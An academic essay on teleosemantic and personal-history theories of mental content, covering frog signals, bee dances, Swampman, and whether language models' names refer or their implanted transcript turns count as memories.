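Millikan looks at the occasions when past frogs' prey-catching systems contributed to their own selection. The systems did so only when there was food where the tongue landed, so on her view the signal means that frog food is there. The frogs also needed oxygen and gravity, but she counts only conditions that vary with the signal, and these don't. Critics reply that some conditions do vary with the signal and still don't seem to belong in its content. An infected fly wouldn't have helped a frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow nearby, but it seems absurd to include the absence of infection and crows in what the signal means.

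Papineau holds that the signal means that there is a flying insect there. He asks what job belongs only to the frog's prey-catching system. If the frog catches an insect but can't swallow it, the swallowing mechanism has failed, so the job of the prey-catching system ends with the catch. In 2003 he had argued that the content was indeterminate, because the signal could equally well belong to a larger system for filling the stomach or digesting prey. He changed his mind after applying Neander's own idea that each component has a specific function.

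Neander herself bases content on the system that produces R. She holds that selection favoured the visual system for responding to certain things by producing R, and that selection can favour only a sensitivity that a system has. A frog's eye isn't sensitive to food value, so R means only that something small, dark and moving is there. She also denies that R is about the light that reaches the eye, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

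The three contents give different verdicts on what the frog snaps at:

| Target | Millikan: frog food | Papineau: flying insect | Neander: small, dark, moving thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nourishing fly | True | True | True |
| A flying insect with no food value | False | True | True |
| A speck of dirt | False | False | True |
| An experimenter's hand | False | False | False |

On Neander's view, a frog can still be wrong, since frogs with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus try to catch hands and even their own legs. She also argues that her answer suits the science of vision, which explains how animals detect visible features before it explains how they detect anything else. Papineau thinks she has wrongly assumed that a part of a healthy animal can't fail just because its surroundings are unhelpful.

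Dretske's theory doesn't settle what an innate signal like this one represents. His own example was a sea bacterium with tiny internal magnets that guide it down to mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it swims up and dies. The magnets may have misrepresented where the mud was or correctly represented the local magnetic north. Selection favoured them for indicating both, because they indicated the mud by indicating north. Similarly, the frog's signal may represent the insect or the light coming from it. In 1986 Dretske concluded that only a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has states with determinate content. By 1988 he no longer required learning for content as such, but he still required it for content that explains behaviour. On that view, the frog's signal might have content, but that content wouldn't explain why the tongue shoots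 out.

Paul Pietroski devised a harder test for Millikan. His imaginary kimu have only one enemy, the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a liking for red and a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise and so escape the snorf, and the mutation spreads. For Neander, the state is about red. Millikan accepts that on her theory it is about there being fewer snorf in that direction, because only this made the climb useful. Pietroski finds that hard to believe of an animal that might not recognise a snorf in front of it and would chase a red flag into a crowd of them. Papineau sides with Millikan as long as the state only sends kimu up hills. He thinks it might well be about red if it also helped them find apples or avoid blood.

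### Desires and rewards

Papineau explains the content of people's beliefs through their desires, which frogs probably lack. As in success semantics, a belief is true when acting on it would satisfy the agent's desires, but Papineau holds that selection determines what a desire is for. A desire counts as a desire for food because selection favoured such desires for getting people fed. If a belief sends a hungry person to the fridge, and going there will satisfy the desire only if the fridge has food in it, the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

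Some false beliefs may be useful, however, which seems to break the link between truth and function. Papineau's chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* discusses the belief that one will come through a fight unhurt. Selection may have disposed people to believe this because it stops them flinching, which it can do whether or not it is true. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, and that its content depends only on the function of helping to satisfy desires. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would rather stay unhurt than win. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he won't be hurt, he may join the battle. The belief has stopped him flinching, but he will get what he wants only if it is true.

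In Dretske's account of learning, selection happens within a single lifetime. Shea illustrates this with an animal that sees a light, reaches to the right and finds a peanut. The reward makes the animal more likely to reach right when the light comes on again. This habit formed because the light indicated a peanut on the right, so the new state linking the light to the reach means that there is a peanut on the right. It has this meaning even if none of the animal's ancestors ever encountered such a light. If an experimenter later turns on the light without putting out a peanut, the state is false.

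### How a new state can have content

Selection can favour only what has already occurred, but people often have thoughts that nobody has had before. Papineau's example is that old tables make good toothpicks. Millikan explains how such a thought can have a function through what she calls derived functions. A simpler case is the chameleon:

1. Selection favoured the mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin because it matched the skin to the background, whatever the background was.
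2. A chameleon now settles on a branch of a particular brown.
3. The mechanism turns its skin that brown.
4. The brown skin has the derived function of matching that branch.

A chameleon's colour can have a function even if no chameleon has ever been that shade before, because the function comes from a mechanism whose job is to match the animal's colour to its background.

Honeybees show how a derived function can give a new signal content. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly off in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. Shea suggests that two seconds of vertical waggling might mean nectar 400 metres away towards the sun. If distance is proportional to time, the rule is:

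distance in metres = 200 × seconds of waggling

A waggle of 2.35 seconds then means that there is nectar at 470 metres, even if no bee has ever waggled for exactly that long, because selection favoured a system that follows a rule relating waggle duration to distance, and that rule covers the new dance. The dance is false if there is no nectar at that distance.

Papineau treats new thoughts in much the same way. The thought about toothpicks gets its function from a system that builds complex thoughts out of simple concepts. The concepts need functions too, but it is hard to believe that any gene spread because it helped people think about toothpicks. Papineau suggests that learning favoured some concepts because of their effects, and that parents may have passed on to their children ways of thinking that aided survival.

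Derived functions can also cover some of what an individual learns. Shea describes a baby, Zeb, who learns to recognise his father, Abe. Babies probably have an evolved mechanism for recognising whichever people they deal with. Since Zeb has been dealing with Abe, the state the mechanism forms has the derived function of tracking Abe. Shea doubts that this works for more general kinds of learning. Someone who learns the song of a loon may be using a mechanism that evolved only to find patterns in sounds. Such a broad function doesn't determine whether the new state is about loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound.

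### The past of a mechanism and the past of a state

The idea of a derived function distinguishes the history of a system from the history of a particular thing it produces. The bees' system for dancing and following dances is very old, while a particular dance may have begun a few seconds ago. The dance gets its content from the system's long history and from its own angle and length. What caused the dance makes no difference to that content. Suppose a nerve fault makes a bee that has found nothing waggle for 2.35 seconds. The dance still means nectar at 470 metres, and if there is nectar there, the dance is true by luck.

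In Zeb's case, however, the evolved mechanism has the job of tracking whichever person the baby deals with, so the mechanism alone doesn't determine whom the state is about. If Abe has an identical twin whom Zeb has never met, the pattern Zeb has learned fits both men equally well. On Millikan's account the state is still about Abe, because Zeb learned the pattern from him. The state's recent past also matters here, but only because the mechanism's job refers to it.

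### Swampman at first and later

At his first moment, Swampman has neither of these histories, so his brain has no selected functions to pass on to the states it produces. Millikan, Neander and Dretske conclude that none of his states has content. Papineau calls him a "fake representer", but his reasons depend on Swampman being imaginary, and he concedes in *Teleosemantics* that a real Swampman would make the theory false.

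The historical theories differ more over what happens once Swampman starts to learn. Dretske's account of learning requires no evolutionary past, so Swampman's states begin to have content as rewards shape his habits. Shea says that standard teleosemantics would deny him content even after a long life of learning. This is true of derived functions, which depend on an evolved mechanism, but Shea also reports that Millikan accepts learning by reward as a kind of selection in its own right, and Papineau accepts learning as a source of functions too. Both views seem to imply that Swampman could acquire some content through learning. Neander's 1991 definition of function requires ancestors, so Swampman's visual system would never acquire a function under it. His learned concepts might acquire functions from some other kind of selection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement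 on which kinds count.

Shea's own theory requires much less history. It starts from what the whole system achieves rather than from a separate consumer, because signals in a brain run forwards, backwards and sideways, and it is hard to find one part whose output could fix what the others represent. An outcome counts as one of the system's tasks if the system can reach it reliably from different starting points, and if natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has helped to sustain that behaviour. Shea also allows for tasks that a designer has set. An internal state gets its content from the relation to the world, such as a correlation, that helps explain how the system performs its task.

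He illustrates this with a machine that moves along a line. An internal register, r, tracks its position, and a fixed number, t, sets where it stops. Its wheels respond to the difference:

δ = t − r

If t is 10 and the machine starts at position 4, δ is 6, so the machine moves forward until r reaches 10 and δ is zero. Suppose that an earthquake in a workshop assembled this machine by chance, and that a fault then makes r read 2 too high, so that the machine stops at 8. Nothing so far makes this a mistake, since one could equally say that the machine now succeeds in reaching 8. But suppose that before the fault the machine had kept itself running by recharging from a power point at 10. Then reaching 10 is part of why it is still running, so stopping at 8 is a failure, and r has misrepresented the machine's position.

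On this view, the simpler parts of Swampman's mind, such as the system that guides his hand when he reaches for something, have no content at first but gain it soon after he begins to act. Shea doesn't extend the claim to beliefs or conscious states, and he allows that Swampman might have contentful thoughts from the start. He says that memory requires a past in any case, so Swampman begins with states that only resemble memories, though he will soon have real memories of the swamp.

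## The view that a thinker's own past fixes reference and memory

A second kind of historical theory holds that what people can think about and remember depends on what they have met, learned or heard of in their own lives. It builds on cases like that of the baby Zeb, who recognises Abe because Abe is the man he has been dealing with.

### Two missing pasts

Millikan wrote about a chance-made double in 1984, before Davidson published his story. She denied that it had any beliefs or hopes because its evolutionary history was wrong, while Davidson objected that Swampman had no personal past. These objections differ, since a human brain that grew up in a vat would have an evolutionary past but no normal dealings with things. Millikan thinks reference needs both, because a person's dealings connect a thought with particular things and evolution determines how they do so.

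*Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography* (Leclerc, 2005) quotes Davidson as requiring "a history of encounters with some of the things we speak about". A person who has learned to apply a word when snakes are around refers to snakes with it. Davidson required encounters with only some things because he thought the words people learn this way anchor the many others they learn without any such encounter.

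Leclerc uses Roderick Chisholm's idea of a rooted property to explain what Swampman lacks. A thing can have a rooted property at one time only if it also exists at another time. For example, nobody can be divorced at noon without having existed before noon. Leclerc counts remembering one's father, recognising a friend and knowing what a word means as properties rooted in the past. The first two clearly are, but functionalists dispute the third, because knowing what a word means looks like an ability, and someone might have an ability without having acquired it in the usual way.

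Leclerc replies that using a word in a new situation requires judging that situation similar to earlier ones, and Swampman has no earlier ones. This argument seems weak, because people seldom think back to earlier houses when they call something a house, and whatever in Davidson's brain classifies things as houses is in Swampman's too. The stronger arguments that a thinker's own past matters concern which thing a word refers to.

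### Twin Earth

Putnam set his Twin Earth story at a time when nobody on either planet knew any chemistry, so nobody knew that Earth's liquid was H2O and the other a different compound, XYZ. Leclerc lays out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. The twins refer to different liquids when they think "water is wet".
2. The content of a thought determines what it refers to, so their thoughts differ in content.
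3. The twins are physical duplicates.
4. So the physical nature of their bodies does not wholly determine what they think.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend that step in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* by pointing out that a visitor from Earth could truly say "There is no water on Twin Earth". The word "water" already meant H2O before chemists worked out the formula, because they discovered what water was and didn't change the word's meaning.

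The argument shows that something outside the head matters, but not that it must be the past, because the twins also live in different places now. Millikan mentions a case that separates the two factors. Someone secretly carries Putnam to Twin Earth and puts him in his double's place. His past connects "water" with H2O, but what people around him call "water" is now XYZ. If he asks for a glass of water on his first morning there, a personal-history theorist says that he is asking for H2O, though he will be given XYZ.

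Millikan asks whether this is only a dispute about words. She compares it with William James's story of campers who argued over whether a man who circled a tree had gone round the squirrel on its trunk, when the squirrel kept turning to face him. The answer there depends on which sense of "gone round" is meant. She argues that we aren't free to choose a sense in the same way for reference, because without history there is no principled way to say which dispositions count.

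### Chains of use

Most people have never encountered most of the things they talk about, so a theory that bases reference on direct contact must explain how one person can pass reference on to another. In the American philosopher Saul Kripke's account, parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, and the name spreads from person to person. Someone who overhears the name "Feynman" can then refer to Richard Feynman even if they can't tell him from any other physicist.

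Mandelkern and Linzen illustrate this with Luke, who has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. According to that sentence, Peano "proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, not because of the information he has.

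On Kripke's account, somebody first fixes a name's reference by pointing at the thing or describing it. Later speakers take the name over, and Kripke thought that they must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to talk about the emperor.

Gareth Evans, a critic of this account, gave more weight to the information speakers associate with a name. He held that a name refers to the main causal source of that information. Luke's information about Peano is wrong, but on this view he still refers to Peano as long as the information comes mainly from him.

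Swampman has no links of either kind when he walks out of the swamp, but he can acquire them quickly. On Kripke's account, he only needs to hear somebody mention Feynman and take up the name.

### Do a model's names refer?

Sceptics hold that a language model can't refer to anything because it receives only strings of symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a clever octopus that listens in on people's messages and learns to imitate their use of "coconut". The octopus has never been on land, so it can't connect the word with coconuts.

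Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a model's training text consists of strings with a history. If ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, the marks don't refer to anyone. If a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces the same claim, its word "Peano" has a history that leads back to Peano, even if the model can't access that history. They imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to converse, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano.

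Kripke also requires a speaker to intend to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this requirement can't be very demanding, since children refer to people without any thoughts about speech communities. They leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention of this kind. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, on Kripke's own view, a speaker must intend to defer to other people in order to borrow a referent.

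Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to explain how a model's words can refer without an intention to preserve reference. He assumes that models have no mental states. In people, he argues, the intention ensures that when they first pick up a name, their use of it continues the earlier use. After that they use the name automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. A model needs some mechanism with the same effect, and Koch argues that training provides one by making the model use words as the training text does. A model without intentions also can't decide to change what a name refers to, as a person could by naming an aardvark Napoleon.

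Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this route needlessly controversial. He objects that models represent words as vectors based on statistics, which isn't how people appear to learn them, and that a model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he is comparing what people and models do with names, which they can do by different means, and that a speaker doesn't have to be able to see a thing to refer to it. Green instead proposes that a model refers because its output is sensitive to grammar. Koch objects that this isn't enough, because someone who knows English grammar and coughs with a sound just like "go" hasn't said "go".

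Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, rejects the chain itself. He argues that training uses human posts only as data about which words follow which, much as a researcher might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. The comparison seems to go too far, because the patterns around "Peano" depend partly on what Peano did, while the number of "and"s would be much the same whoever the books were about. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's description of its workings, although he accepts that it isn't introspecting.

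Wheeler still thinks that a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers meant it to produce true answers and succeeded. He compares them to a bank's automatic emails to "Samuel". Wheeler and his son are both named Samuel and share an email account, yet each email refers to one of them, even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Koch and Wheeler agree that human text is necessary but disagree about how it gives the model's names their reference.

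Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, reach the same result differently. They hold that models are outside our speech communities, but that a model's words can inherit meaning because the model copies them from human text and combines them in ways sensitive to what makes that text intelligible. Names that a model invents for new things are harder for this view to explain, since there is no earlier use to copy.

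Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, accepts that causal chains fix the reference of proper names but objects to explaining all reference by history. Some philosophers say that a model refers only after training on human feedback. Suppose the feedback leaves one model's weights unchanged because they were already optimal. The models before and after training are identical, yet only the second would refer. Søgaard finds this absurd. A historical theorist already accepts that physical duplicates can differ in content, so the objection will do little to persuade her. She can also accept that an ordinary copy of a model keeps the original's reference, because its weights come from the original, just as a photocopied letter still refers to the people it names.

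Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that names carry reference into a model but says that a name's chains of use don't fully explain what the model refers to. A model can tell Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Chains of use lead back to both cities, so something in the model's present computation has to select one.

### Whose Leeds?

Koch allows that a model can also pick up a name outside training, from a user who knows the name and includes it in a message. If the provider doesn't train on the conversation, this link lasts only as long as the chat.

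In the implanted text, "Leeds" refers to whatever the developer used it to refer to, as it would in an email. When the model then writes "Leeds" itself, it can draw on both the developer's use and a great deal of training text. In both, the name normally refers to the city in Yorkshire.

But Leeds is also the name of a village in Kent, and a developer who lives nearby might mean the village. Koch's argument seems to extend to this case, because a model that predicts the next token continues the text in front of it as well as the practices in its training data. If so, the model's next "Leeds" refers to the village. Evans's account suggests that it refers to the city, because most of what the model associates with the name comes from there. This would show if the model started giving advice about trains from King's Cross. Rhee's point also matters, since an earlier mention of Maidstone in the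 conversation might lead the model to take "Leeds" as the village.

In other variations, the reference has only one possible source. If the developer types the name of a private person who appears nowhere in the training text, the name can get its reference only from the developer. If a disk fault puts "Leeds" into the transcript, there is no typist, which leaves only training. And if the prefill stops after "The train to" and the model supplies "Leeds", the reference comes from training, unless the user had already mentioned the place.

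"The train to Leeds" works differently from a name because it is a description. Leclerc contrasts wanting the particular sloop a neighbour has just bought with wanting a sloop one hopes to build some day. Only the first desire is about an actual boat. Similarly, if the developer had looked at a timetable and had the 9:40 in mind, the model's use of the words might refer to that train, but if the developer made the time up, there is no actual train for them to refer to.

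All this concerns words. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, and the names in a printed book refer even though the book has no thoughts. The personal-history theorist needs a further premise, that a state caused by words is about what the words are about. This is plausible for Luke, who reads a sentence and forms a belief. For a model, it depends on whether the state does enough to count as a belief.

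### What remembering requires

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the causal theory of memory its classic form in their article "Remembering" (1966). Roughly, someone remembers an event if:

1. she now represents it with reasonable accuracy;
2. she experienced it at the time; and
3. the experience left a state in her that now helps to produce the representation.

Martin and Deutscher use a story to show why the third condition has to mention a lasting state. A man sees a car accident and describes it to a friend. He then loses his memory of it in a second accident, and the friend tells him what he had said. Some time later he forgets this conversation but can still describe the first accident. His description is accurate, and his experience of the accident is one of its causes, but only through what the friend told him. He has therefore relearned the facts and does not remember the accident.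 They called the lasting state a memory trace and required its structure to correspond to what the person experienced.

On Martin and Deutscher's account, a person can remember something without believing that he remembers it. They describe a painter who paints a farmyard that he thinks he has made up, until his parents recognise it as a place he saw as a child. The implanted sentence "I checked the timetable" is the reverse case. The model may take it to be true and plan accordingly, but nobody checked the timetable, so there was no experience to leave a memory trace.

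The causal theory faces a difficulty even when the model did call the timetable tool three turns ago. If the provider has kept the intermediate results, the model still uses the states that the tool's answer produced. If the provider has deleted them, the model computes them again from the text, which seems more like hearing the story back from the friend. The outcome is the same either way, and it would be odd for memory to depend on how a server manages its storage. A defender of the theory could avoid this difficulty by counting the stored transcript as part of the system that remembers.

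Sydney Shoemaker's 1970 idea of quasi-memory drops the requirement that a remembered experience be one's own. A quasi-memory is otherwise like a memory, and must still have the right sort of causal link to somebody's past experience. Derek Parfit later imagined surgeons copying a man's memory traces of Venice into a woman who has never been there. She seems to remember the city, and has a quasi-memory of his visit.

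A developer who really looked up the train before typing "I checked the timetable" would come closer to giving the model a quasi-memory than one who made it up, because the developer's experience would be among the causes of the model's state. But the experience would reach the model as a sentence, and if that were enough for quasi-memory, anyone who read a travel book would quasi-remember the trip. A better candidate would be an activation vector that a researcher records while one copy of a model reads a real timetable and then adds to another copy.

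Kourken Michaelian's simulation theory, set out in *Mental Time Travel* (2016), holds that remembering is a way of imagining the past and requires no causal link to the remembered episode. People use the same system to imagine last week's journey as they use to imagine next week's, and it fills in details from many sources. They remember an episode when this system works reliably and aims to represent an episode from their own past, even if no trace of that episode survives.

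Michaelian's account is the most permissive of the three, but it doesn't make the developer's sentence a memory. If nobody checked, there is no past check to remember, and the sentence didn't come from any ability the model has to reconstruct its own past. The account matters more when a check did happen and somebody has deleted the record. On Michaelian's account, a model that reliably worked out from the rest of the conversation that it must have looked at the timetable would arguably remember doing so, while Martin and Deutscher would call this an inference.

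### Testimony and the forged diary

A person can come to believe things about her own past without remembering them. If a friend tells her "You checked the timetable last night", she may believe it, and her belief refers to the timetable through the friend's words. Implanted text is similar to testimony because one party's words give another a belief. But someone who hears testimony knows it comes from somebody else and can ask how they know, whereas the label on an assistant turn presents the developer's words as the model's own.

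The turn's label also affects what "I" refers to. If the developer looked up the train and writes "I checked the timetable" under his own name, the sentence is true. If the same sentence appears in the assistant's turn, readers take "I" to mean the assistant, and it is false. No chain of use explains this difference, because what "I" refers to depends on who is speaking, or who seems to be.

A forged diary entry is a closer analogy for implanted text. Suppose a woman finds "Checked the timetable, 9:40 to Leeds" in her own diary, in a good imitation of her handwriting. The entry gets a definite meaning from the forger's command of English. She believes it and sets out for the station. She doesn't remember checking the timetable, and her belief wouldn't be a memory even if the entry happened to be true.

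Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed a similar notebook in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down addresses and looks them up later, and Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook holds some of his beliefs. They considered requiring that Otto had endorsed the information in the past and that it was in the notebook for that reason. A forged entry would fail this condition, but they weren't sure the condition was necessary, since someone might acquire beliefs through memory tampering.

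The comparison with the diary is limited because the diary's owner also has memories of the evening, and may recall that she was at the cinema. A model that took part in no earlier conversation can draw only on the transcript and its general training.

### The personal-history verdicts

Davidson's own requirement might rule out content in all five cases. If language requires direct encounters with some things, a model that has only received text doesn't meet the requirement, even if its words trace back through other people's use to the things themselves. The verdicts below follow the more permissive version, on which a model's words can refer to things through other people's use of those words. They also assume that the model's state functions enough like a belief to count as one.

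In case 1, the model can believe that a train leaves for Leeds at 9:40, and "Leeds" refers through both the developer and the training text. The user has already mentioned a 9:40, so if she saw it on a departure board, the model's belief may be about that train. But the model doesn't remember checking, even if it would probably have written the same words itself, since writing them wouldn't have given it a check to remember.

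"Leeds" refers in the same way in Case 2, since a name keeps its reference when it appears in a French lesson. But no user has mentioned a train. Unless the developer had one in mind, the model's belief is at most that there is some train at 9:40.

The edited record in case 3 gives the most distinctive result. The model did call the tool, so "I checked the timetable" is true, and on a causal theory that accepts the transcript as a trace, the model may remember doing so. The entry it received began as the timetable's line for the 9:14. If the edit preserved that connection, "the train to Leeds" refers to the 9:14, and the model falsely believes that this train leaves at 9:40. The belief would be false even if another train to Leeds left at 9:40, although a functionalist who looked only at the description "a train to Leeds at 9:40" would then call it true.

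With activation injection (case 4), any reference to Leeds has to come from the model's training or from the texts used to make the vector. A vector made from general writing about railways gives the model no reference to a particular train and no memory of one. If the vector came from another copy of the model reading a real timetable, the model might have a quasi-memory of that reading.

The chance-built model in case 5 refers to nothing at first. Wheeler says that an accidental duplicate of a language model would not be stating truths. A person who types "Leeds" to it offers it a chain to join, but neither training nor designers gave it the function of continuing other people's use of the name, so it does this only by accident. Koch requires a mechanism that ensures continuity. Whether an accidental one is enough is much the same question as whether Swampman can take up "Feynman" from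 the first person who says it. Davidson would allow that both could come to refer over time. Millikan would not, because even a long conversation can't provide an evolutionary past.

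## Whether Swampman refutes the selection-history view

Davidson told the Swampman story in support of a historical view of thought, and critics of teleosemantics later turned it into an objection to one. In steps, the objection runs:

1. If teleosemantics is true, no possible being has contentful mental states without a history of selection.
2. Swampman is a possible being without a history of selection.
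3. Swampman has contentful mental states.
4. So teleosemantics is false.

"Selection" here includes learning, and the objection concerns Swampman at his first moment, before he has learned anything. The argument is valid, so a teleosemanticist has to reject one of the premises. Functionalists support premise 3 by arguing that Swampman's states do for him everything that Davidson's did for Davidson.

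Hardly anyone rejects premise 2, though Millikan makes fun of it. She reports biologists' complaint that large molecules such as haemoglobin form only through a long series of reactions in the right order, not when their parts simply collide. Physics seems to allow another route, in which Davidson's body decays in the swamp and the motion of every particle then reverses. But this Swampman would be running backwards, with "memories" of the movements he was about to make. Millikan offers this as comic relief, and the Swampman objection requires only that a duplicate be possible, however unlikely.

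### Real kinds and the swampcow

Millikan and Neander both rejected premise 3 in a 1996 journal symposium on Swampman. Neander's article was titled "Swampman Meets Swampcow". A swampcow is a duplicate of a cow formed by chance. Biologists assign animals to species by descent, so a swampcow is not a cow, and Swampman is not a human being. Millikan reports that Neander thinks it is not philosophers' place to change the biologists' definition. Since a swampcow can look and moo like a cow without being one, perhaps Swampman can talk and plan like a believer without having beliefs.

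Neander's swampcow case supports teleosemantics only if believing something is more like being a cow, which depends on history, than like eating grass, which doesn't. A critic can agree that the swampcow isn't a cow and still say that it eats grass.

Millikan also used her theory of real kinds to explain why anything should depend on how biologists use a word. A real kind is a group whose members support many fairly reliable inductions, "not accidentally but for good reason". A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Millikan counts even the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, a car model, as a rough real kind. The essence of a real kind is whatever makes its members alike, which is inner constitution for gold and shared history for a species.

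Davidson belongs to more than one real kind. He and the reader are both members of *Homo sapiens*. He and Swampman are the only members of a kind defined by one very exact inner constitution. Someone who examined Swampman could infer that Davidson spoke French with an accent, which nobody could work out by examining other people. But Millikan denies that any real kind includes both Swampman and the reader. She considers an argument that seems to prove otherwise:

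1. Humans generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one.
2. Davidson has one, so Swampman probably has one.
3. So, because humans generally have a salivation reflex, Swampman probably has one.

She accepts the argument but says that the "because" in its conclusion expresses only a logical connection. Nothing in the world connects Swampman's features with those of humans in general. Swamp people have nothing in common except that each happens to match some human. Chance could as easily have produced something slightly different from a given swamp person, or something slightly different from that, and so on through starfish to the Eiffel Tower. This series has no boundary that marks off a group for a science to study.

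Millikan adds that Swampman has no birthplace or native language. He is neither tall nor short, because those words compare a person with his biological group. His organs don't work properly or improperly. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then making soup is as much its function as thinking. She concludes that he doesn't think truly or falsely, and so doesn't think at all.

Millikan seems right that human psychology doesn't cover Swampman the way it covers ordinary humans. A doctor could set his broken arm using an anatomy textbook, but she would first need evidence that he was built like a human. However, human psychology isn't the only relevant science. On Millikan's own theory, the signals of bees and frogs have content, so human descent can't be what unites representations. She says that belief and desire are the same sort of kind as the human species. But some kinds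 don't depend on history, since a molecule of H2O that formed by chance in the swamp would be water. To defeat premise 3, Millikan needs to show that belief is more like a species than like water, and her argument about species doesn't show this.

### Belief and H2O

Papineau used to say that a powerful theory could overrule everyday judgements about strange cases. He became dissatisfied with this view during an argument with a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, who asked whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau first replied that Swamppeople might be conscious even if they had no beliefs. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing people seems worse because they make plans and form relationships, but a being without contentful states can't plan anything.

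In 2001 Papineau therefore tried another reply, which rejects premise 1. It distinguishes the everyday role of belief from the states that fill it. The everyday role of water is to be the clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemists discovered that H2O fills it. In an imaginary desert, a dying traveller would gladly drink XYZ, the liquid from Putnam's Twin Earth. This is no evidence against chemistry, because chemists never claimed that only H2O could play water's role. Papineau argues that teleosemanticists have likewise discovered that states with a history of selection fill the role of belief in the actual world, though states without such a history might fill it in an imaginary one. It would be wrong to eat the people in that imaginary world, because moral concern depends on the role.

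Whether Swampman's states count as beliefs depends on what the word "belief" refers to when we talk about imaginary situations. Kripke thought that "water" refers, even in such talk, to the stuff that plays water's role in the actual world. If "belief" works the same way, Swampman has no beliefs. But if "belief" refers to whatever fills the role in the situation under discussion, or to the role itself, he has as many beliefs as Davidson. In 2001 Papineau thought teleosemantics could leave this question open.

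The reply succeeds against the objection as stated, because the theory no longer implies premise 1. But functionalists could almost accept the revised theory, since they can agree that evolution produced all the beliefs there have been so far. According to Papineau, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson said in 2002 that it hardly differed from functionalism.

The reply also assumes, as Papineau acknowledges, that few or no swamp creatures actually exist. He thinks a theory can dismiss a few actual exceptions for the sake of simplicity, as chemists might say that rare molecules of heavy water, which contain a heavier form of hydrogen, are not really water. But if there were many Swamppeople, selection would not unite the states that fill the belief role, and teleosemantics would be false.

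This makes the nature of belief depend partly on how many swamp people there are. Suppose one appeared, then a thousand, then a billion. Nothing about Davidson's beliefs would change, but at some point teleosemanticists would have to admit that selection had never been what made them beliefs. Papineau can answer that chemistry is in the same position, and this is a fair answer if belief is like water. If half the world's lakes had contained XYZ, nobody could have discovered that water was H2O.

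### What a history can explain

Peter Schulte denied this in "Why Mental Content is not Like Water" (2020). On Papineau's account of the paper, Schulte accepts that every state that plays the role of belief in the actual world has a history of selection, but argues that this doesn't show what belief is. Being H2O makes something water because the molecular structure explains why water behaves as it does. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but that isn't what makes it water. Similarly, a history of selection doesn't explain what a belief does now. If a man's belief that there is food in the fridge sends him to the kitchen, the present state of his brain explains why, and the matching state would send Swampman there too. The explanation should therefore appeal to something the two have in common.

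Schulte suggested that the theory might be repaired if the everyday idea of belief includes a standard that true beliefs meet and false ones don't, and selection explains that standard. Papineau rejects this. He had already agreed with Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson that an "ought" can't be derived from biology. If the standard is only a convention, like not wearing socks with sandals, selection history isn't needed, because functionalists can also distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

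Instead, Papineau distinguishes why a particular member of a kind has its features from why the same features occur together in member after member. He thinks the essence of a kind is whatever explains the second. For water, molecular structure explains both. But copies of *Moby Dick* share every word because they all derive from one original, and nothing inside the copies explains why they match.

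Selection can also explain why features occur together. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, large mouths or beaks and an ability to swoop. They didn't inherit this combination from a common ancestor. Each lineage evolved it separately because its members caught insects in flight. Papineau calls such groups functional kinds, and he argues that representation is one of them. He lists five features that representational systems in very different animals share:

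- One part of the system produces signals and another uses them to fit behaviour to circumstances.
- The system has a range of signals for a range of related circumstances, such as insects in different places.
- It can recognise the same thing under varied conditions, as a monkey recognises a leopard from several angles.
- It builds its final signals out of intermediate ones, such as signals for the edges of objects.
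- Conditioning adjusts both what sets off the signals and how the animal responds to them.

Sophisticated eyes evolved independently in dozens of lineages, as did other senses, so common descent can't explain why these five features go together. Papineau's explanation is that selection repeatedly favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. He identifies representation with having been selected to do this, and he now treats "belief" as the name of a kind, which refers to that same kind even when we talk about imaginary situations. So in 2022 he accepts premise 1, rejects premise 3 and says that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

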